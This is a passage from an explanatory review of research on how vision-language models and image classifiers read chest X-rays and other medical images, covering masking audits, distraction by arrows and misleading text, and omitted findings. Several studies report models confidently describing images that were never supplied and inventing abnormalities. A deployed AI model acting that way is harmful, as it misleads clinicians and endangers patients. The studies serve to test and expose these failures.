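Judged by hits alone, the added nodule made the radiologists worse. Their d′ was about the same or slightly higher, which fits the finding that they had become more reluctant but no less accurate. (The last two values are rough because they come from rates averaged over readers and thresholds.)

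The formula assumes that the evidence for the object follows bell curves of equal width in images with and without it. If so, d′ converts to an AUC of 0.60 for the first invented model and 0.95 for the second. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z, so small tests usually need a correction.

Other models err by missing abnormalities that are present. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* describes a University of Zurich laboratory's test of six VLMs on 247 chest radiographs, with CT scans as the reference. Specificity was moderate to excellent, but even the most sensitive model found only 27.3% of the nodules. The models missed these nodules without a competing task, so a test of inattentional blindness has to show that a model can report the object when it has no other task.

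### Giving a model a narrow task

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) included this check by giving each model the same material with different instructions. For the first experiment, Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans instead of using images. Each description included a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that puts pressure on the heart and lungs).

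When Shin asked the four models to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

A second experiment was closer to the gorilla studies. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images and asked the same models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. Neither GPT model mentioned the star while counting ribs, while Haiku mentioned it in 50% of cases and Sonnet in 54%. When asked to describe everything, the models mentioned it in 79% to 96% of cases.

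Shin also ran the models on images without an added object. The models raised no false alarms while counting ribs. When asked to describe everything, GPT-4o reported a nonexistent artificial object in 36% of the images, so some of its apparent hits may have been luck. The d′ values were still between 1.38 and 2.32, so all four models could detect the objects to some extent. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because this comparison used only 11 images. Two of the original 12 weren't radiographs, and there were duplicates, but the main result held when Shin excluded these.

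#### Blindness or obedience?

A model told to report only the nodule has done what the user asked if it leaves out a pneumothorax. Shin replies that instructions play the same role in the human experiments, where people miss the gorilla because someone told them to count passes.

That is a fair defence of the practical concern, since a hospital that gives a model a narrow task may never hear about the pneumothorax, whatever the reason. But it doesn't show that the model failed to notice. The radiologists in the gorilla study said afterwards that they hadn't seen the gorilla, whereas a model might register the star and leave it out as irrelevant. Asking the model afterwards wouldn't settle this, because it can usually examine the image again before answering.

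Claude Opus 4.8's results suggest that at least some of these omissions depend on how a model selects what to report. It reported the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases with a narrow instruction. Even when Shin explicitly forbade it to mention any other finding, it still reported the dangerous one in 96% of 24 scenarios. GPT-5 never reported it under a narrow instruction, but many of its responses were empty, which left only nine usable pairs for the nodule work-up and 21 for the stricter instruction.

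A second model can catch the omissions. GPT-4o mini's 24 nodule reports all left out the dangerous finding. Shin gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 along with the original descriptions and asked it to flag anything important that was missing. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 similar descriptions without a dangerous finding, it raised three unnecessary alerts. This test also used text, so the second model only had to notice that the report lacked a finding already described in words.

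### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A classifier with one score per finding processes the whole image in a fixed sequence of calculations and produces all its scores together. No finding comes first, so none can end the search early or take up working memory, and the main explanations for satisfaction of search don't apply.

A model can still make errors that outwardly resemble a radiologist's. The classifier that Cooke and colleagues trained on edited radiographs made such errors when a patient had two diseases, probably because each edited image had only one disease added. The nearest human equivalent is the mere presence effect, which doesn't depend on what the radiologist finds first.

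A VLM that writes a report is more like a human reader because it works in sequence, generating each word from the image, the instruction and the words it has already written. After describing a large tumour, it could end the report before mentioning a small pneumothorax, especially if the reports in its training data were short. The description of the tumour could also make it more likely to report findings that usually occur with tumours. In the Idis experiments, blocking a model's access to what it had written about the added objects improved its final answers, so earlier text can make later output worse.

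In another of Shin's experiments, models asked one narrow question about the nodule wrote 189 characters on average and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. When asked three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Haiku mentioned the finding in 88% of cases. The GPT models still never mentioned it, so a longer response isn't enough by itself. The questions changed along with the length, so it's hard to say how much length mattered even for Haiku.

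None of this shows that one finding causes another to be missed. Shin changed the instruction and kept the second finding in place. A test for satisfaction of search would keep the instruction the same and add or remove the second finding, as Berbaum and colleagues did. The instruction would need to ask for a full report, since a model that omits a finding the user didn't ask for may only be doing what the instruction says. In Shin's small pilot with real chest radiographs, one model reported an enlarged heart in an open description but left it out when counting ribs. However, the language models that judged the responses disagreed too often about real findings to give reliable figures.

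Models are easier to test than people in one respect. Hults and colleagues explain that a person can take a true inattentional blindness test only once, because anyone who has noticed one gorilla will look for others. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier images, so researchers can test it on thousands. But a gorilla may be a poor choice for testing models. The original experiments are famous, and a model trained on descriptions of them could treat a search task on a scan as a cue to look for a gorilla. An unexpected but ordinary finding, like the breast mass, would avoid this problem, and it would be more useful to know whether models detect it.

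## Covering and swapping parts of chest X-rays

Shin kept the scan the same and changed the instruction. Keeping the question the same and changing the image shows more directly what an answer depends on. This doesn't require an image generator, because a researcher can cover a region with a black box or swap in another patient's radiograph. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did both with eight open-weight systems.

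### How the audit works

Five of the eight systems take an image and a question. Three are general-purpose models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two are medical models (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). Two language models served as controls and received only the question. The eighth system, a simple classifier built on an image network called RAD-DINO, received only the image. The results may not apply to leading commercial models, since none were tested.

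Of the 2,548 yes-or-no questions, 1,852 ask whether a named finding is present in a chest radiograph. The rest ask whether a sentence from a report describes the image accurately. For 452 questions, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the researchers knew where to put a mask. The finding is present in all 452.

Lotfinia and colleagues took the answers that were correct on the original image and counted how many changed:

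| Measure | Change to the image | Share of correct answers that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) | Another patient's radiograph, same label for the target | Stay the same |
| Opposite-label flip rate (OFR) | Another patient's radiograph, opposite label for the target | Change |
| Causal grounding rate (CGR) | A black box over the target | Change |
| Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) | A black box of the same size elsewhere | Stay the same |

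For a patient with a pneumothorax, the same-label swap shows another patient's pneumothorax, so the correct answer is still "yes". The opposite-label swap shows a chest without one, so the answer should change to "no".

A high flip rate isn't enough, because a model that answers at random also changes its answers often. Two further measures subtract the changes that shouldn't have happened:

*swap specificity premium = OFR − (100% − UAR)*

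*grounding specificity premium = CGR − (100% − IS)*

A model that answers by coin flip changes half its answers after either swap, so its swap premium is 50 − 50 = 0. A model that never changes its answer also gets 0, and a perfect model would get 100.

Gemma's results with the masks show how the second formula works. With the target covered, 105 of its 352 correct answers changed, so its CGR is 29.8%. With a box over a comparable region elsewhere in the chest, 328 of 363 stayed the same, so its IS is 90.4% and 9.6% changed. The premium is about 29.8 − 9.6 = 20.2 points. (The published figure is 19.8, because it uses only the 348 cases that Gemma answered under both masks.)

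The number of cases varies because Gemma sometimes declined to answer, and the audit's main figures exclude those refusals. Declining is arguably the best response, though, when a box hides the region in question. If refusals count as changes, Gemma's CGR rises to 33.2%.

### What the swaps showed

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the right answer reversed, and 22% to 26% when it stayed the same. The difference between the two rates, called the swap premium, was 23 to 31 points. The models clearly use the image, but they kept about half of the answers that had become wrong.

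Irrelevant content probably accounts for only part of the 22% to 26%. The new radiograph has the same label for the target but shows a different patient, with different devices and incidental findings. The target itself may also be fainter in the new image, and the automatically extracted labels can be wrong.

The opposite-label swap has a related weakness, because a chest without a pneumothorax usually has no drain either. A model that relies on drains would therefore change its answer and appear to pass. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a changed answer may reflect devices or other findings that accompany the target.

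Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the right answer reversed and 13.6% when it didn't, so its answers didn't follow the label. LLaVA-Med changed none, because it said "yes" whenever it answered. Each system fell into the same category as before when the researchers repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions about radiographs from another hospital.

### Covering the target and covering something else

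Lotfinia and colleagues placed the irrelevant box either in the corner of the image farthest from the target or in an anatomically matched place, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The farthest corner often contains little of the lungs.

| System | Changed with the target covered (CGR) | Unchanged with a far corner covered (IS) | Unchanged with a matched region covered (IS) | Grounding premium (matched) |
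| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 19.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

(Mistral is missing because it answered "yes" to only 25 of the 452 questions.)

The three vision-language models that used the image kept 90.2% to 97.0% of their correct answers when the box was in a far corner and 84.7% to 90.4% when it covered a matched region. They still kept 66.5% to 82.5% when it covered the target, which hid the marked evidence. Qwen kept 82.5% with the target covered and 86.5% with the matched region covered, a difference of only 4 percentage points.

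These averages provide almost no evidence about pneumothorax. Of the 37 pneumothorax cases, Gemma had only two correct answers that could be tested with the target covered, and Qwen had one.

#### Why so few answers changed

A model that still answers correctly after the mask is applied may be using part of the finding that remains visible, rather than a shortcut. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box and the mask covered only one of them. Even a single box may not cover the disease well. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did.

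A model can also score well by giving the same answer to most questions. One of the text-only controls, MedGemma-27B-text, answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, 4.5 points higher than Gemma scored with the images.

The best evidence that a low CGR need not indicate a fault comes from two radiologists who read 100 of the same images with the same masks. When the target was covered, the first changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the second changed 13.3%. The three models fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%. The radiologists were told to give their best judgement from the rest of the image, and a large effusion or an enlarged heart often leaves signs outside its box. On the images where the first radiologist considered the box accurate, that radiologist changed 62.2% of their answers and the models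 changed 18.9% to 35.9%.

Irrelevant masks also had similar effects on people and models. The first radiologist kept 95.3% of their correct answers with a corner covered and 90.7% with a matched region covered, almost the same as the models. The second kept all of theirs with a corner covered and didn't read the matched version. But the radiologists saw each version in a different session, and people can change their minds between two readings of the same image. The models ran with randomness turned off and almost always gave the same answer to a repeated input, so their changes are easier to attribute to the mask.

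The RAD-DINO classifier has the largest swap premium of any system (41.8 points) but is very little affected by the mask. It therefore uses the image but seldom depends on the marked region. Either a shortcut or real signs of disease elsewhere in the image would produce this pattern.

A model's confidence doesn't help identify which answers depend on the target. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the target was masked and 99.7% for those that didn't.

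### Three traps in the stability figures

#### The other side may have the same disease

Because many diseases affect both lungs, a mirrored box meant to cover an irrelevant region may cover a relevant one. With the box in the mirrored position, the three models kept 81.1% to 88.8% of their correct answers. When the mirrored box would have overlapped the target, the researchers shifted it along the same side of the chest instead, and the models kept 94.5% to 97.2%.

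This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a mirrored box overlaps the target mainly when the target is near the middle of the chest. Many of the shifted cases are probably enlarged hearts, so the two groups contain different diseases.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant boxes covered evidence, and edema (fluid throughout the lungs) is the clearest example. It had the lowest stability of any finding with enough cases, at 42.4% to 66.7% with a matched region covered and 72.7% to 88.1% with a corner covered. A model that changes its answer because the box has hidden half the edema is responding to missing evidence rather than being distracted.

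In 11 cases, the target's box was so large that the replacement in the corner overlapped it. The models kept only 70.0% to 72.7% of their correct answers in these cases, but 11 cases are too few to affect the averages much.

#### A black box is itself unusual

Radiographs don't normally contain black rectangles, so covering part of one may change a model's answer because the image looks strange, rather than because something is hidden. This could explain why Qwen changed almost 10% of its correct answers when only a corner was covered. A box in the corner can also hide the letters that mark left and right, which some networks use as a shortcut.

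The grounding premium deals with this by subtracting the changes caused by an irrelevant box. This works only if a box is as disruptive over the finding as it is over an irrelevant area, and a black rectangle in the middle of a lung may look stranger than one in a corner. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that editing the finding out of the radiograph, as RadEdit does, would be a more faithful test.

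#### Ignoring the image gives perfect stability

LLaVA-Med scored 100% on irrelevant-mask stability, as did the two controls that never received an image. Judged by stability alone, these would be the three best systems in the audit. Stability is therefore useful only alongside a measure of sensitivity to the target, such as CGR, on which LLaVA-Med scored 0%.

Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted version of LLaVA-Med and didn't compare it with the original, so the released model may not have the same fault, though the lesson about stability holds either way.

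Accuracy doesn't necessarily reveal such a model. On a separate set of 80 images that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and the three radiologists scored 58.8% to 81.3%. On a set of 200 images, half without the finding, two radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and the eight systems scored 50% to 73%.

### Removing the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, covered a much larger part of the image. They trained classifiers of the same type to detect five findings, including effusion, on 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They used five versions of the images: complete, with only the lungs visible, with the lungs blacked out, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline.

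The classifier trained on complete images had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion when the lungs were blacked out, and 0.47, no better than guessing, when only the lungs were visible. The fluid collects around the lungs, so cutting along their outline may remove it, and the low score doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the disease. When the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible, the AUC was 0.91. Blacking out the lungs can also leave signs of disease in the image, because disease can change the shape of the blacked-out area.

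The rectangular masks avoid the second problem by hiding the outline too. Classifiers trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle blacked out still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who viewed images with the lungs hidden by either kind of mask identified only 2 of the 35 findings, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

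The edges of these radiographs therefore contain information about disease that a network can learn but a doctor can't easily see. This information could come from the patient's position, a device or the settings of the X-ray machine. As with the knee X-rays and beer, this doesn't show that a classifier trained on complete images uses the same information.

Sourget and colleagues looked for direct evidence with SHAP, which covers parts of an image to estimate how much each contributes to the classifier's score. In one example, a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart. The heart itself also contributed, so the classifier used both the target and an incidental finding.

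The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, with a classifier for glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. This time the classifiers seemed to rely much more on the relevant part of the image. Classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of image had an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.68 on complete images and 0.58 with the disc blacked out. With a rectangle around the disc blacked out, the AUC was 0.44.

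A further test cast doubt on this. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones, the AUC of the classifier trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. It was apparently using the size of the disc, which isn't a sign of glaucoma on its own. Masking can therefore show that a model relies on the right region without showing that it uses the right feature within that region.

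### Blurring instead of covering

Blurring removes fine detail but leaves the overall appearance of an image intact. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) used blurring to compare radiologists with neural networks on mammograms. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 breast examinations, with each examination blurred to a random one of nine levels, from none to severe. They saw each examination only once, so that remembering a sharper version couldn't help. Five networks processed every examination at every level, and a statistical model estimated the readings that the radiologists hadn't made.

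The results depended on the type of lesion. Blurring microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both the radiologists and the networks worse. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less able to separate cancers from other cases. The networks relied on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. When the researchers analysed all the lesions together, this difference disappeared.

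The radiologists also marked up to three of the most suspicious regions in each image. Makino and colleagues blurred only the inside of these regions, only the outside, or the whole image, then reran the networks. Much of the fine detail the networks used for soft tissue lesions was outside the marked regions.

That detail may be relevant. In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the detail used for soft tissue lesions spurious, but suggested that some of the detail used for microcalcifications might be a new sign of disease. The 2022 version says only that radiologists ignore the detail used for soft tissue lesions, and that it is unclear whether networks and radiologists use different features for microcalcifications.

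As with the black boxes, unfamiliarity may explain part of the result, because the networks had trained only on sharp mammograms. When the researchers trained networks on blurred ones, blurring no longer affected how well the networks separated soft tissue cancers from other cases, so the fine detail was not essential for that task.

#### Checking a report phrase by phrase

All these tests need a question with a fixed set of answers. A drafted report may contain a dozen statements, some of which the image supports and some of which it doesn't. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, introduced a method called CLEAR that checks each statement separately:

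1. It splits the report into short phrases, such as "small left pleural effusion".
2. Another model, MAIRA-2, finds the region of the image that goes with each phrase. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and has the original model write the report again.
4. It measures whether the phrase survives in the new report, and how much worse the phrase now matches the image.
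5. It combines these measurements into a risk score for the phrase.

If the model still reports an effusion after CLEAR blurs the area where the fluid should be, that part of the report may not have come from the image. This is like testing sensitivity to the target, but for one sentence in one patient's report.

CLEAR distinguished unsupported phrases from supported ones with an AUC of 0.80 in reports that MedGemma wrote for a large set of chest radiographs, compared with 0.77 for the best of eight other methods. For reports by Lingshu, another medical model, the AUC was 0.75 compared with 0.65. An AUC of 0.80 means that CLEAR ranks an unsupported and a supported phrase in the wrong order one time in five, so it is better suited to choosing phrases for a person to check than to deleting them automatically.

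Zou and colleagues also replaced the blur with a black mask, the average grey level or random noise. For MedGemma on the same images, the AUC stayed between 0.796 and 0.798. This suggests that the unnatural look of a black mask matters less here than one might expect, although CLEAR combines many measurements and could compensate for some of the differences.

CLEAR's main weakness is with normal findings. Phrases that deny a finding or describe something as normal appeared in 80% of its false alarms and 87% of its misses. Blurring a healthy region often leaves "no pleural effusion" in the report whether or not the model used that region. The method also can't detect a finding missing from the report, because it starts from the report's own phrases.

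For most of the evaluation, Zou and colleagues used two language models to check whether each phrase was supported by a reference report or answer, and kept only the cases where both agreed. Radiologists don't mention everything they see, so a correct phrase could still be labeled a hallucination. In a smaller test on 200 phrases with labels checked by clinicians, CLEAR's AUC was 0.80 for reports and 0.82 for answers to questions, again better than the alternatives.

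### Answers with no image at all

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) took covering part of an image to its extreme by leaving the image out entirely. It put 200 questions about missing images to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind benchmarks often use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

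Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. When they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, it named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. If a hospital radiograph failed to upload, such a model could invent an abnormality without anyone noticing that the image was missing.

Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Some of this is luck, since guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. In the most extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on question-and-answer pairs from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain that score, so the model must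 have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

Asking a model to guess understates the problem. Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was just asked the question. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the two prompts put the model into different modes, but they haven't identified the mechanism.

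The proposed remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On one, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing would score about 20% on a five-option test, so the lower figure can't be a fair measure of how well the model interprets images. The filter removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck along with the flawed ones, and many of the remaining questions have wording that suggests a wrong answer.

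Lotfinia and colleagues avoided much of this problem through their choice of questions. Their test includes 1,300 questions about 13 findings, and the question about each finding is worded identically for 50 patients who have it and 50 who don't. The wording therefore can't help a model tell these patients apart, and the text-only model MedGemma-27B-text had a balanced accuracy close to 50% on these questions. The researchers also tried removing the image or replacing it with a photograph of a cat. Gemma declined every question about a finding when there was no image, and when given the cat photograph, it usually replied that there was no chest to examine. Qwen answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions when there was no image.

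## Arrows, labels and accompanying text

Hospitals add letters to radiographs to mark left or right or to identify the person who took the image. People who prepare teaching cases and journal articles add arrows. The image also usually comes with text, such as the reason for the examination or an earlier report. Unlike the letters, this text can be real evidence about a disease. An arrow's reliability depends on who drew it.

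### Letters on the radiograph

*Deep Learning Algorithms for Interpretation of Upper Extremity Radiographs* (2022) is an early study of these letters. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and collaborators took 40,561 radiographs of arms and hands from MURA, a public Stanford collection. They trained three networks of the same type to separate normal images from abnormal ones. One network received the original images, another the images with a black box over the letters, and the third only the letters.

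The network given only the letters had an AUC of 0.638, which is better than guessing, so some letters must be more common on abnormal images. This could happen if, for example, one technologist mostly works in the emergency department. The network trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.844, and covering the letters raised this to 0.857 (p = 0.02).

A radiologist also inspected heat maps for 500 test images. The network trained on the original images emphasised the letters in 89% of the test images. With the letters covered, the network emphasised bones and other anatomy in 91%.

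The heat maps make the problem look worse than the AUCs do. The letters alone gave an AUC of only 0.638, so a network that reached 0.844 must have learned a great deal from the anatomy. The experiments with randomised weights showed that heat maps are an unreliable guide to what a network uses. The change in AUC is better evidence, and it was small. These networks are also an older type that does not accept text as input.

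Such marks do more harm when they are more closely associated with the disease. Hospital markings harmed the COVID-19 detector so much because they separated the two groups almost perfectly. Physics World mentions a skin cancer classifier that had learned to detect the ruler included for scale in photographs of malignant lesions.

### Arrows that point at the finding

Unlike a letter, an arrow on an image is meant to show the viewer where to look. If a model answers correctly only because of the arrow, its test score will overstate how well it reads unmarked images.

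Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, counted 4,970 manual marks or overlays across 13,940 images from six collections of medical exam questions. They then selected 200 questions in which a mark pointed to a finding that mattered for the answer, erased the mark with an image editor, and ran 16 model configurations ten times on both versions.

Erasing the marks made little difference on average. The mean change ranged from a loss of 1.8 percentage points for the Qwen3.5 models to a gain of 0.2 for the MedGemma models. Some individual models depended more on the marks. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.6 points, while the larger GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing.

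The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether they needed the mark to answer correctly. Qwen3.5 models mentioned or relied on the mark in 41% of their explanations, but the answer was right with the mark and wrong without it in only 14% of those cases.

These small effects don't show that the models ignore arrows, because many of the questions are easy to answer from the text. Across the six collections, 13 open-model configurations scored an average of 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it, so a mark on the image could do little to raise the score.

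In *Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology*, Denner, Bujotzek and colleagues (2024) found much larger benefits in a task without exam questions. They used two older models, BiomedCLIP and BMCA-CLIP, which score how well an image matches a short description such as "a chest X-ray with signs of [disease]". Both had learned from figures in scientific articles, where arrows are common. The researchers drew red arrows, boxes or circles where radiologists had located a disease.

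On one test set, an arrow raised BiomedCLIP's AUC from 0.621 to 0.726, and a circle raised it to 0.775. The largest gain for any mark was 0.185. Shifting the marks by up to 25% reduced the benefit, but the models still did better than with no mark.

Part of the gain may come from the position of the mark rather than from closer analysis of the disease. A circle around the heart suggests an enlarged heart even to someone who can't read a radiograph. The lung nodule results fit this explanation. The models had to decide whether a nodule was malignant, and its position reveals much less about that. With an arrow, BiomedCLIP's AUC was still about 0.55. Denner and colleagues point out that this task is difficult even for experienced radiologists, which could also explain the result.

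All these marks were on or near a real abnormality. A distraction test also needs arrows that point somewhere else.

### Arrows in the wrong place

MC-CXR (Multi-Context Chest X-ray), a benchmark from August 2026, includes such arrows. It contains 240 chest radiographs from a public collection, each with a target label that a radiologist confirmed or corrected. The radiologist also chose a misleading label for each case, a plausible diagnosis that the current report didn't mention. For example, if the target is an effusion, the misleading label might be pneumonia.

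A model first sees the radiograph alone and picks one of twelve labels, including "no finding". It then answers again with one of five things added, each in a reliable and a misleading version:

- The reason for the examination
- A report on an earlier radiograph
- A preliminary note about the current one
- An earlier radiograph, either from the same patient or from a different patient who had the misleading diagnosis
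- An arrow, pointing either at the abnormality or somewhere else

For the misleading text, the radiologist rewrote the original so that it implied the misleading label, and kept other details the same.

The *switch-to-wrong rate* is a flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the addition. The *context-aligned error rate* is the share of those new wrong answers that match the misleading label. If a model gets 50 radiographs right, then gets 20 of them wrong after the addition and picks the misleading label for 15 of those 20, its switch-to-wrong rate is 40% and its context-aligned error rate is 75%.

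The developers tested ten VLMs. Seven were open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters or thereabouts, including MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and three were commercial models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The models had to reply with a single letter, and the commercial ones ran on minimal reasoning effort. These are the averages over the ten models:

| What was added | Switched to wrong, misleading version | Switched answers matching the misleading label | Switched to wrong, reliable version |
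| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary note | 78.1% | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Earlier report | 60.9% | 64.7% | 28.1% |
| Reason for examination | 45.6% | 64.2% | 31.3% |
| Arrow | 61.7% | 16.5% | 42.4% |
| Earlier radiograph | 35.7% | 18.0% | 29.2% |

#### The correctly placed arrow

Most of the disruption seems to come from having an arrow in the image at all, and a smaller part from where it points. A stray arrow turned 61.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, but an arrow pointing straight at the abnormality still did so for 42.4%, more than any other reliable addition.

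Even the 19-point difference between the two arrows is uncertain, because they appeared on different sets of images. The correct arrow was available for 163 radiographs, all with an abnormality, since a normal radiograph has nothing to point at. The wrong arrow was available for 199, which appear to include normal radiographs. An arrow on a normal radiograph suggests an abnormality, so the model may be especially likely to change its answer from "no finding". Comparing the two arrows on the same 163 radiographs would remove this problem.

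The 42.4% switch-to-wrong rate may be compatible with the finding that arrows help, because it counts only the answers that arrows made wrong. An arrow could correct more answers than it spoils and still have a high rate. The models and tasks also differ. The two older models scored descriptions, while the MC-CXR models chose among twelve labels.

The ten models averaged about 24% accuracy on the image alone and 19.4% with another patient's earlier radiograph added, a drop of between 4 and 5 points. Losing 35.7% of the correct answers would by itself have lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, so some wrong answers must have become right. Much of the switching therefore looks like instability in both directions rather than a consistent shift towards error.

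#### Lucky answers

Accuracy on the image alone ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. Random guessing among twelve labels would score 8.3%, so the lowest-scoring model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, did no better than chance. Its switch rates are based on the 20 radiographs it labelled correctly, possibly all by luck. The best model's rates are based on only 86 radiographs, and the arrow tests used even fewer.

Guessing could account for nearly all of the 28.8% average switch rate for the five reliable additions. Suppose a model can read 17% of the radiographs and guesses on the rest. It will guess right on another 7%, for a total of 24%, the average in this benchmark. If adding anything to the image makes it guess again, it will lose eleven twelfths of its lucky answers, or about 27% of all its correct ones. In this example, guessing would not be enough to explain the rates for arrows.

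Some of the wrong answers may also be nearly right. The twelve labels include "lung opacity", "consolidation" and "pneumonia", which can all describe the same white area. If a model changes its answer from "pneumonia" to "lung opacity" when an arrow points at that area, the new answer counts as wrong under the benchmark's rules, though few doctors would say the arrow had distracted the model.

The reference labels are probably less of a problem. A second radiologist reviewed 51 cases and confirmed the target in 43, was unsure about six and had concerns about two. This review covered the misleading text but not the arrows.

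MC-CXR doesn't test incidental disease. Its developers excluded every radiograph with more than one definite abnormality, so a wrongly placed arrow never pointed at a second labelled disease. If a patient has a small pneumothorax and an old rib fracture, an arrow on the fracture might mislead a model much more than an arrow on healthy lung would.

### Why text has a stronger pull

In MC-CXR, 74.6% of the answers that switched after misleading text matched the misleading label, compared with 17.6% of those that switched after a misleading visual source. The share was higher for text in all ten models. Misleading text therefore tended to replace the right answer with the particular wrong one it suggested, while arrows and earlier radiographs led to more varied answers.

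If a model picked at random among the eleven wrong labels, it would match the misleading one 9% of the time. The visual rate is about twice that, which suggests that the misleading label had a weak influence. However, the radiologist chose misleading labels that were plausible for the case, so a model might often confuse them with the target anyway. A better baseline would be how often the models chose the misleading label when they saw the radiograph alone.

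The comparison is also biased towards finding that text causes more errors, because a note can name pneumonia and an arrow can't. An earlier radiograph can show pneumonia, but the model has to recognise it. These models recognised the finding on only about a quarter of radiographs, so even a model that always copied the diagnosis from the earlier image would give the misleading label about a quarter of the time. The developers acknowledge that the visual cues may have been less specific. A sentence such as "note the base of the right lung" would be a fairer match for an arrow, because it directs attention without naming a disease.

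The same contrast appeared in everyday images, where Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant text generally did more harm than an unrelated picture.

#### When a mark and a sentence disagree

*When Prompts Mislead* (Park and Park, 2026) tested what happens when a mark on an image conflicts with a sentence in the prompt. FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina, had to decide whether each of 100 images showed bleeding or drusen (yellow deposits). Its accuracy was 58% on the plain photographs and 75% when an outline marked the abnormality. Adding a sentence that named the right finding raised accuracy to 85%. A sentence that named the wrong one lowered it to 46%, even with the outline still there. When the prompt also told the model to describe the lesions step by step first, accuracy fell to 36%.

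Here too, the sentence named a diagnosis, while the outline showed only a location. The experiment tested one model with about a billion parameters. The model's baseline performance was not far above chance, so it may have been getting little information from the image that could outweigh the text.

Larger models can also give text too much weight. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight VLMs chest radiographs with clinical text from the patient's record and asked whether each radiograph was normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When they instead kept the text and replaced the radiograph, GPT-5 still gave the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost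 identical.

GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. Following the more informative source is sensible on average, but it makes the radiograph nearly useless for catching a mistaken note. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on brain scans and found that text printed inside an image can have the same effect.

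Instructions help only if they say what to do when the image and text disagree. Restrepo and colleagues told the models to give the image priority over the text, with no meaningful effect. MC-CXR reports a similar result for telling GPT-5.5 that the current image was the primary evidence. But when GPT-5.5 was told to prefer the image if the two disagreed, the switch-to-wrong rate fell from 76.7% to 41.1% for misleading notes and from 54.8% to 37.0% for misleading earlier reports. MC-CXR tested this instruction on 73 radiographs and did not test it with arrows.

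#### Irrelevant history

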